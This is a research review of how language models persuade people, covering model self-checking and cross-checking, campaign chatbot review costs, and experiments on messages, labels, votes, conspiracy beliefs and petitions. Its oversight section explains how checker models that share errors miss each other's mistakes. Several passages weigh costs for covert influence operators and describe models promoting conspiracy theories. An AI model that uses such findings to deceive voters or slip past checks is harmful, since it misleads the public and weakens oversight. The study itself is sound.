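In the worked example, (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) gives the correct failure rate, q, of 1%. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.5% but the operator still assumed 2%, the same 2.88% flag rate would again give an estimate of 1%, when q was actually about 0.4%. When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong, so someone still has to read a good number of the flagged messages.

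### Blind spots that writer and checker share

The cheapest way to check messages is to have the model review its own work. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models could correct errors in someone else's text but failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the same errors in their own. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 41.4%, and newer models may do better. Prompting the models with a word that signals a correction removed most of the gap, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not apply it. An operator can therefore catch more errors by presenting the draft to the model as another writer's work.

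That doesn't help when the model labels the false claim as true. A different model might catch the error, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

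A checker that shares errors with the model it checks is too lenient, because it approves any mistake it would have made itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Across nine judges, models received higher scores the more their mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after accounting for accuracy.

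Adding more checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. With φ at 0.39, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and the best single model did about as well as the majority vote. People also disagree about many of these items, so the models may share fewer errors on plain matters of fact.

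In the worked example, two independent checkers that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 10 of the 1,000. If their misses had the same correlation of 0.39, they would miss about 45. The second checker would still roughly halve the number of failures that get through, but it would also raise the number of good messages stopped from about 2,000 to 3,200.

Sending only the doubtful cases to a second model has the same weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models repeated 96% of the errors about which Jev was most confident, when about 50% would be expected by chance. An operator also cannot safely treat agreement between models as proof. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that share a consistent error leave no contradiction to detect. A person who knows the campaign is more likely to notice such an error, which is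 a reason to have people read some of the messages that every checker has passed.

### Throughput, variety or control

Operators who want fewer failures than a checker lets through can have people approve every message. Doing this for conversations costs less than the earlier figures for mass posting might suggest. Deseret News reports that in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, the texting company Convos messaged more than a million voters for a political committee and generated over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. If each conversation had eight short replies to review, reviewers working at 90 an hour would need about 890 hours, at a cost of $22,000, or $2.20 a conversation. Five or six people could do this if voters' messages arrived evenly. But voters tend to answer soon after a mass text goes out, so many would have to wait for a reply.

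Another option is to let the model choose among answers that staff have approved. It might still pick the wrong answer, but it can't invent an endorsement. The campaign gives up variety, since everyone who asks about library hours gets the same paragraph. It also needs people to handle questions that no approved answer covers. If such questions accounted for 5% of 100,000 replies, staff writing 15 replies an hour would need more than 330 hours to answer them.

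Letting the model write its own answers from approved documents keeps more of the variety but gives less control. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a small model that answered students' questions about policies this way. Human raters gave its answers an average of 1.63 out of 2 for sticking to the documents but only 1.24 for being correct. GPT-5.4, as the checker, gave them 1.44 for correctness, so an operator relying on GPT-5.4's scores would have overestimated how correct the answers were.

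The remaining choice is to accept some errors. In the worked example, reviewing all 100,000 messages costs about $28,000, while reviewing only the 2,880 that the checker stops costs $800 and lets 100 failures through. Full review costs about $270 for each additional failure it prevents, assuming that reviewers miss nothing. If q were 0.1% instead of 1%, only ten failures would get past the checker, and preventing each would cost about $2,700. Full review therefore becomes harder to justify as the model improves, unless a single failure could do serious damage.

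Tom Carroll of Convos writes in Campaigns & Elections that a campaign can disown a fabricated advertisement but is responsible for whatever its AI tells a voter. He is most concerned about wrong answers on where to vote or what identification to bring, which are hard to detect and could stop someone from voting. These questions have fixed answers, so a campaign loses little by using approved text for them. It can give the model more freedom on subjects where a clumsy reply would only embarrass the campaign.

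A covert operator who only wants to fill a discussion with noise can accept far more errors, since the accounts are disposable. Errors that repeat across accounts, such as the ChatGPT refusal messages posted in 2023, are less acceptable. Errors also matter more to an operator who wants readers to trust a particular fake persona, since one absurd reply can reveal that the persona is fake.

Campaigns seem aware of the risk but do not always have rules for managing it. In May 2026 Anchor Change surveyed 68 campaign professionals, and 75% named inaccurate or misleading output as their biggest concern about AI. Most used AI for internal work such as research, and only 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters. A third had no AI policy, so probably nobody had decided which messages a person must read before they go out.

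## Whether a single written message changes beliefs

A message that follows its instructions exactly may still not persuade its reader. People read most posts, letters, articles and advertisements at most once, and can't argue back. In experiments, single messages written by language models usually move average opinion by about 2 to 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, roughly as far as messages written by people.

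### Experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Participants gave their opinion of a policy before and after reading a message of about 200 words. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points, compared with a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. Across four other policies, including a carbon tax, the average effect was 3.2 points.

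In the first two experiments, members of the public also wrote messages, and these were about as persuasive as the generated ones. In the smoking experiment, the researchers offered $100 for the most persuasive human message. In the weapons experiment, 94% of those who read a generated message thought a person had written it. Across both experiments, readers rated the writers of generated messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers.

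Bai and colleagues also had people pick the most promising of five generated messages. This added 0.9 points across the two experiments, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. Even a gain that small could be worthwhile if the chosen message goes to thousands of people, since picking it only requires reading five drafts.

The messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. In an exploratory analysis of the same two experiments, the effect was 5.2 points smaller among strong Republicans than among strong Democrats. The average effect was less than 4 points, so the messages may not have changed strong Republicans' views at all.

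*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six propaganda articles with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same subjects, three for each. Journalists or researchers had linked the six originals to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. The researchers surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the original article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version.

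Two of the 18 generated articles did not make the intended claim. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Goldstein and colleagues also report 52.7% agreement when they improved the prompt and counted only the best of the three articles on each subject. But they used the same survey answers to pick the best articles, so luck probably inflates that figure. A propagandist would have to test the articles first to know which were best.

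A rise of 19 percentage points in the share who agree isn't directly comparable to a shift of 2 to 4 points in the average answer. The claims were also obscure, so few readers would have had a firm opinion about them. The original propaganda was not hard to match, since only 38.7% of readers found those articles trustworthy.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with eight professional political consultants in the late-2023 role-playing experiment described earlier. When it was given no partisan role, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants on right-leaning arguments, such as the claim that American elections are rigged, but there was no clear difference on left-leaning arguments.

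All eight consultants were Democrats, so they were probably arguing against their own beliefs in the right-leaning messages. The left-leaning messages are therefore the fairer comparison, and on those GPT-4 did about as well as the consultants. Even then, the consultants were writing in a format they may seldom use, without the colleagues and weeks of preparation that a real campaign might provide.

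By then readers had become more suspicious, but no better at telling whether an AI had written a message. About 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages thought an AI had written them, as did 25% of those who read the consultants' messages.

### Messages from newer models

Newer models have been modestly more persuasive at most. In the 2025 *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 write 200-word messages for British readers. The reported advantage of conversations over these messages implies that each model's messages moved readers by about 7 points. GPT-4's generic messages moved readers by 6.2 points in the earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, but on different issues.

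*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison with human writing. British adults wrote paragraphs about their political opinions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version from the writer's own rating, notes or draft. In June 2026, 7,996 other people read a selection of these paragraphs, and the AI versions moved them 1.4 points further than the human ones.

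The AI version was 2.9 points more persuasive where the AI had greatly changed readers' impression of the writer, but no more persuasive where it had changed that impression only a little. AI made the biggest difference to weak writing, so part of the 2.9-point advantage probably reflects the poor quality of the human versions.

The AI versions also made writers seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Most writers said they would not want this, but writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not solve the problem. A charity that helps supporters write to politicians could therefore send letters that sound more extreme than its supporters are.

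### Why a small model comes close to a large one

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether bigger models write more persuasive messages. In April and May 2024, they showed messages from 24 models to some of their 25,982 American participants. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The researchers gave all 22 the same further training on 10,000 general instructions and answers, so that differences in this training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, so the main analysis assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

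Every model wrote three messages on each of ten issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points, and the effect grew with the logarithm of size:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size / smaller size)

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger adds 2.9. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the first 2.9 points require 63 billion more parameters, and the next 2.9 require another 630 billion. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better, and it implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over a model with 300 billion. These forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve, and one that fitted less well allowed gains of up to 5 points.

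Some small models were more persuasive than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a model with 7 billion parameters should be 4.7 points less persuasive than one with 300 billion, but Qwen1.5-7B was about as persuasive as the two commercial models. No model was significantly more persuasive than a set of human messages that had worked well in earlier research.

Small models were probably less persuasive because they more often failed at the basic task. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on the subject and one for arguing the right side. They estimated that models averaging 2 points or less were not persuasive at all, and that persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Both commercial models already scored the full 3 points. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no significant link between size and persuasiveness. Message length,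 reading level and emotional or moral language did not significantly predict a model's persuasiveness either.

This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the score may be a proxy for some other quality that improves with model size. But it would explain the diminishing returns, since a larger model can improve little on one that already reliably writes 200 clear words in favour of the assigned position.

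Today's cheap models can almost certainly do that. GPT-6 Luna costs one-eightieth as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so an operator who wants 100,000 different short posts has little reason to pay for the frontier model. The price hardly matters for a single letter that goes to everyone. A better model may still be worth paying for if it makes fewer factual errors or follows a complicated brief more closely.

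The choice of message mattered more than a large increase in model size. After accounting for the model and the issue, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, although garbled messages from the smallest models probably caused some of that spread. An operator who could identify the better of two such messages would gain about 1.9 points on average, but identifying it takes a large test, as it does with campaign advertisements.

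### Advertisements written by a model trained on clicks

None of the models in the size experiment were trained to persuade. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested a small model trained on the performance of real advertisements. The researchers are all current or former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook.

Facebook advertisers had often tried several texts with the same image and audience, so Meta had records of which text drew more clicks. Researchers used pairs of these texts to train a reward model that scores advertising copy. To create AdLlama, they then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to write copy that scored well, with a penalty for excessive length.

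For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to receive suggestions from either AdLlama or a version of the same model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Those with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, against 3.1% for the others, a difference of about two clicks per thousand views. The relative increase was 6.7% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 13%).

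This test has an advantage over the survey experiments because people saw the advertisements in their ordinary Facebook feeds and nobody paid them to read. But it compared two models, so it can't show whether AdLlama writes better than people do. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. Facebook shows the better-performing versions more often, so part of the gain may have come from the extra versions.

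A click is also poor evidence that a belief has changed. Even for commercial advertisers, Meta's researchers treat clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to train a model reliably.

### What the average of human and machine comparisons hides

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and people, from seven papers with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation is 25 points, that interval runs from about 1 point less persuasive than people to 2 points more, which would include the 1.4-point advantage that Röttger and colleagues later found.

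Models are probably more persuasive in some circumstances and people in others, even though the average difference between them is near zero. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. Results also vary a good deal across the static-message experiments described above, only some of which are in the meta-analysis.

| Human writers | Model and date of test | Model's advantage |
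|---|---|---|
| Covert propagandists | GPT-3, December 2021 | −3.9 points in the share who agree |
| Members of the public, on a smoking ban | GPT-3, late 2022 | +0.3 points |
| Members of the public, on a weapons ban | GPT-3.5, late 2022 | −0.5 points |
| Democratic consultants, left-leaning arguments | GPT-4, late 2023 | No clear difference |
| Democratic consultants, right-leaning arguments | GPT-4, late 2023 | +3.4 to +6.3 points |
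| Members of the public, on many issues | Three models from 2025, June 2026 | +1.4 points |

The meta-analysis combines seven comparisons of static messages with five of conversations. Some studies measured support for a policy, one measured whether people followed advice in a quiz, and another measured how effective a vaccination message seemed. Five of the static comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and two used GPT-4, so the average includes no single messages from newer models.

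Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the model, the subject and whether people could reply. Together these factors accounted for 82% of it, and static messages appeared much less persuasive than conversations. But the analysis estimated five effects from only 12 results and ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise.

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which covers 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis found no overall difference between AI and humans in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, though AI changed participants' intentions less. It also includes AI newscasts and live chats, so it is only indirect evidence about written messages.

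### Telling readers that a model wrote the text

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content in some cases. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested how such a label affects persuasion. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed a third group no label.

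Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, but the experiment had no group that read nothing, so that figure may overstate the messages' effect. Readers who saw the AI label moved only 0.1 points more than those who saw no label, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. The label also did not significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older readers, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

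The wording may have weakened the label's effect, since "expert AI model" is a flattering description. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages. Other studies have had mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites evidence that a label can make political arguments less persuasive.

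Tests with chatbots suggest that readers care more about whether a chatbot is biased or trying to persuade them than about whether it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 13.1 points among people who saw an AI label and 12.6 among those who did not, although 97.8% of the first group remembered the label. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, however, reduced its effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. This reduced ChatGPT's effect on their economic misconceptions by 28%.

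Labels work better on images than on written arguments. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, and learn from the label that it isn't. The strength of an argument for paying student athletes, by contrast, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

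A plain AI label would therefore probably make a campaign's signed letters only slightly less persuasive, and readers can already tell that the campaign wants something from them. Readers seem to penalise the sender's motives, which an influence operation hides, and such an operation is unlikely to obey a labelling law.

### Forced reading, immediate answers and paid participants

Apart from Meta's test, nearly all this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to read the messages, so it doesn't show whether people would read them otherwise. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows how much this can matter, though it tested chatbots rather than single messages. One openly persuasive conversation inside a survey moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, but eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect.

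The experiments also measured opinions in the same survey that presented the message, usually straight after it. Readers may still have the argument in mind then but forget it by the following week, so the results of Bai, Goldstein, Röttger and their colleagues do not show whether any effect lasts until polling day. The results could underestimate what an operator can achieve in one way, because Goldstein and colleagues point out that propagandists can show people many articles making the same claim, whereas participants in their study read only one on each subject.

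Some participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in online surveys. Such guessing would not explain differences between two persuasive messages, but it could still inflate the measured effect of any message compared with none.

Paid participants are also more attentive than the public, partly because researchers remove those who aren't. In the smoking experiment, 2,096 people responded to the advertisement, and 1,203 remained after researchers excluded those who failed attention checks, gave incomplete answers or already strongly supported the ban. The sample in the model-size experiment had too many liberals, Democrats and women. Unrepresentative samples are probably a smaller problem than participants' attentiveness, since Bai and colleagues' third experiment matched the American population on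 several characteristics and found an effect similar to the first two. But even a representative sample consists of people who agreed to take a survey and read what it showed them.

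## How much a conversation with a model changes votes, beliefs and actions

Unlike a letter or an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In the main experiments, conversations lasting several minutes changed stated votes by about 2 to 10 percentage points and reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 9 to 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale. They raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 13 to 20 percentage points. Almost all the participants had signed up for a paid survey, and few people have such conversations outside a study.

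It is uncertain how much the back-and-forth adds to persuasion. In the *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinion 2.9 and 3.6 points further, respectively, in conversation than with a single message. In smaller experiments, Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Stated votes in three elections

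Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans took part (404 Media, *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*). Each talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation.

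Science in Poland reports that, in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of video advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

One of the paper's referees asked how much an average shift like this matters if, for example, a firm supporter moves from 100 to 98. Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's own bot with those who talked to the rival's.

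| Election | Candidate | Difference in the share who would vote for the candidate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 points (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 points (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 points (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 points (4.5 to 14.4) |
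| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 points (2.2 to 10.3) |

Each difference combines the effects of two bots arguing for opposing candidates, so a campaign should expect a smaller effect from its own bot alone. The share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris bot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump bot. In Canada, the rises were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. These are before-and-after changes, with no comparison group.

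The effects in Canada and Poland were at least twice as large as those in the United States, probably because American voters already had firm opinions of both candidates, particularly Trump. Opinions also shifted more on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. About 500 people discussed the measure, and Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports a shift of nearly 15 points among those who had been sceptical.

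Instructing some bots in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence made them less persuasive overall. The effect on stated votes was clearest for Poilievre, whose share rose by 2.5 points after conversations with these bots, compared with 7.2 points with bots without that instruction. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in stated votes for Carney or the two Polish candidates.

The American bots also encouraged their candidate's supporters to vote and discouraged the opponent's supporters from voting. Encouragement raised Harris supporters' estimates of their own chance of voting by 2.4 points and Trump supporters' by 2.6. At least half of each group had already put their chance at 100%, so many estimates could not rise. Discouragement had no detectable effect on either group.

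Before-and-after changes can misstate a bot's effect, as the Canadian turnout results show. Carney supporters who first put their chance of voting below 100% raised their estimates by 5.4 points after talking to the pro-Carney bot, while those who began at 100% lowered theirs by 1.2. That drop probably occurred because people's answers vary each time they are asked and an answer of 100% can't rise, not because the bot put his firmest voters off voting. The same random variation probably explains part of the rise among the others.

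When the researchers surveyed the American participants again more than a month later, about a third of the 3.9-point effect remained, or about 1.3 points, according to a referee's report in the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The same referee noted that nobody had measured what participants did, such as whether they voted. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this study and the *Levers* study, Argyle judged the models effective but not extraordinary persuaders.

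### Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements

The claim that a chatbot was four times as effective as a video advertisement relies on advertisement results from other studies, which had different participants and survey conditions. Chen, Kalla and Le criticise such comparisons in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their two experiments tested seven models on 19,145 people and included a direct comparison with advertisements.

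In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video of a person arguing that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition. Others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. Each of the four chatbots had a larger estimated effect than the campaign video.

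The researchers planned the same test for an argument against a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used the result for a similar advertisement from their earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave an effect of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The direct evidence that chatbots have larger effects than advertisements therefore comes from one advertisement on one issue.

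Participants also spent much longer with the chatbots than with the video. A typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the model, whereas the video lasted a minute at most. The experiment compares one conversation with one viewing, so it can't show whether a chatbot would do better than several advertisements lasting as long in total.

These figures count supporters, so they look larger than effects reported as an average shift on a scale. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, for example, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations was equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question.

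The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people. This time the bot always argued against the participant's existing view, whether the participant supported or opposed either policy. Some bots were told simply to persuade, and others were told to persuade by giving information.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
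| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people who supported the policy, in the direction the bot argued. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok the least, as in the first experiment. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude shifted support by 16.7 points and Grok by 10.7, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 there was only about 2 points and could easily be chance.

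An operator also can't rely on a ranking of models that was made with a different instruction. GPT-5 had the highest estimated effect of the four models with the plain instruction and the lowest with the information instruction. Across all the models, asking for information didn't increase persuasion, although it did in the *Levers* study.

To look for an explanation, Chen, Kalla and Le had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to contact a state representative, were most strongly linked to attitude change, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain instruction. Attitudes changed less in conversations where the bot put more effort into rebutting the participant. Neither link establishes causation, because a bot may suggest action when someone already seems to agree, and has more to rebut when someone resists.

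Participants moved further when the bot argued for a policy than when it argued against one. Claude, for example, raised the share of supporters by 26.2 points among people who began opposed and lowered it by 11.8 points among people who began in favour. These were different groups of people, so the models may argue better for liberal positions or the opponents may have been easier to move. The experiments measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether a chatbot's advantage over an advertisement lasts.

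### Belief in conspiracy theories

The longest-lasting effects come from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, and a model condensed this into a statement that they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the belief with one group and discussed an unrelated topic with a comparison group. Belief fell by about 20% in the first group, and the reduction was still there two months later.

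A 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64, which is still on the believing side of the scale. Even so, the result surprised many researchers, because earlier corrections of conspiracy theories usually had modest effects, especially on committed believers.

Later experiments found the same effect in harder cases. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet talk with some of them. Belief fell substantially in that group compared with two control groups. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when few facts were settled. Conversation reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. That reduction was about half the size of the smaller of the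 two effects in the original experiments.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The first used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original version | 10.9 |
| First | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
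| First | Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Original version | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning clearly weakened the effect. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect, so some of the other changes may have mattered a little. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Sending one message is much cheaper for an operator than running a chatbot, but the operator has to know already what the person believes and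 why.

Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% of those who talked about something else. The conversation reduced belief by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world and by 14.7 points among the rest, but this difference could be due to chance. The participants had volunteered for online surveys and may not include the most committed believers.

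The replications are not fully independent of the original study, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on the antisemitism experiment and on *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). That paper found that the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

Models can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed average belief substantially. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative, and trusted AI more after talking to it. Very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against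 the theory, and a later correction reversed the effect of the conversations that promoted it. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a theory, so the choice of model can matter more to a dishonest operator who wants to promote one than to an operator who wants to argue against it.

### Signing petitions and giving money

A campaign usually wants people to vote, donate or sign a petition, and people may not do these things even if their opinions change. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Conversations lasted about seven minutes, and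 the comparison group talked with a model about a neutral subject like recycling.

Participants who said they were willing to sign went to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026.

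The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and the conversation raised the average donation by 8 pence. In the second, the share of participants who directed a 25-pence donation to the petition's sponsor rose by 6.1 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with professional fundraisers in soliciting real donations.

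The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, models told to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but they raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, the information strategy was again very effective at changing opinions, but it raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the strategies, which included emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

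Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.48 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link remains possible. The correlations compare methods, not individuals, so they don't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

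The best explanation for the difference is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. An opponent can become less hostile and still refuse to sign, whereas a supporter may only need someone to ask at a convenient moment. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where bots changed candidate preference mostly among opponents and raised the intention to vote mostly among supporters.

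A charity that wants signatures should therefore probably start with its existing supporters, and measure signatures when it compares briefs. Signing took only a minute or two and the donations came from money the researchers had just provided, so these results give little indication of whether a chatbot could persuade someone to volunteer or give £50 of their own.

### Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

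Little of the effect on conspiracy beliefs probably comes from participants guessing the researchers' aim and answering to please them. If participants were doing this, those who knew that the AI was meant to change their minds should have reported larger drops in belief, but in *Just the Facts* their average drop was slightly smaller (9.1 points against 10.9).

In the version without evidence, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, and they then rated the same statement again, so they had much the same opportunity to lower their rating out of politeness. Their belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the original version. If politeness affected both versions equally, it could account for at most about a third of the original fall. Some participants might have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, but this is unlikely to explain an effect that lasted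 two months.

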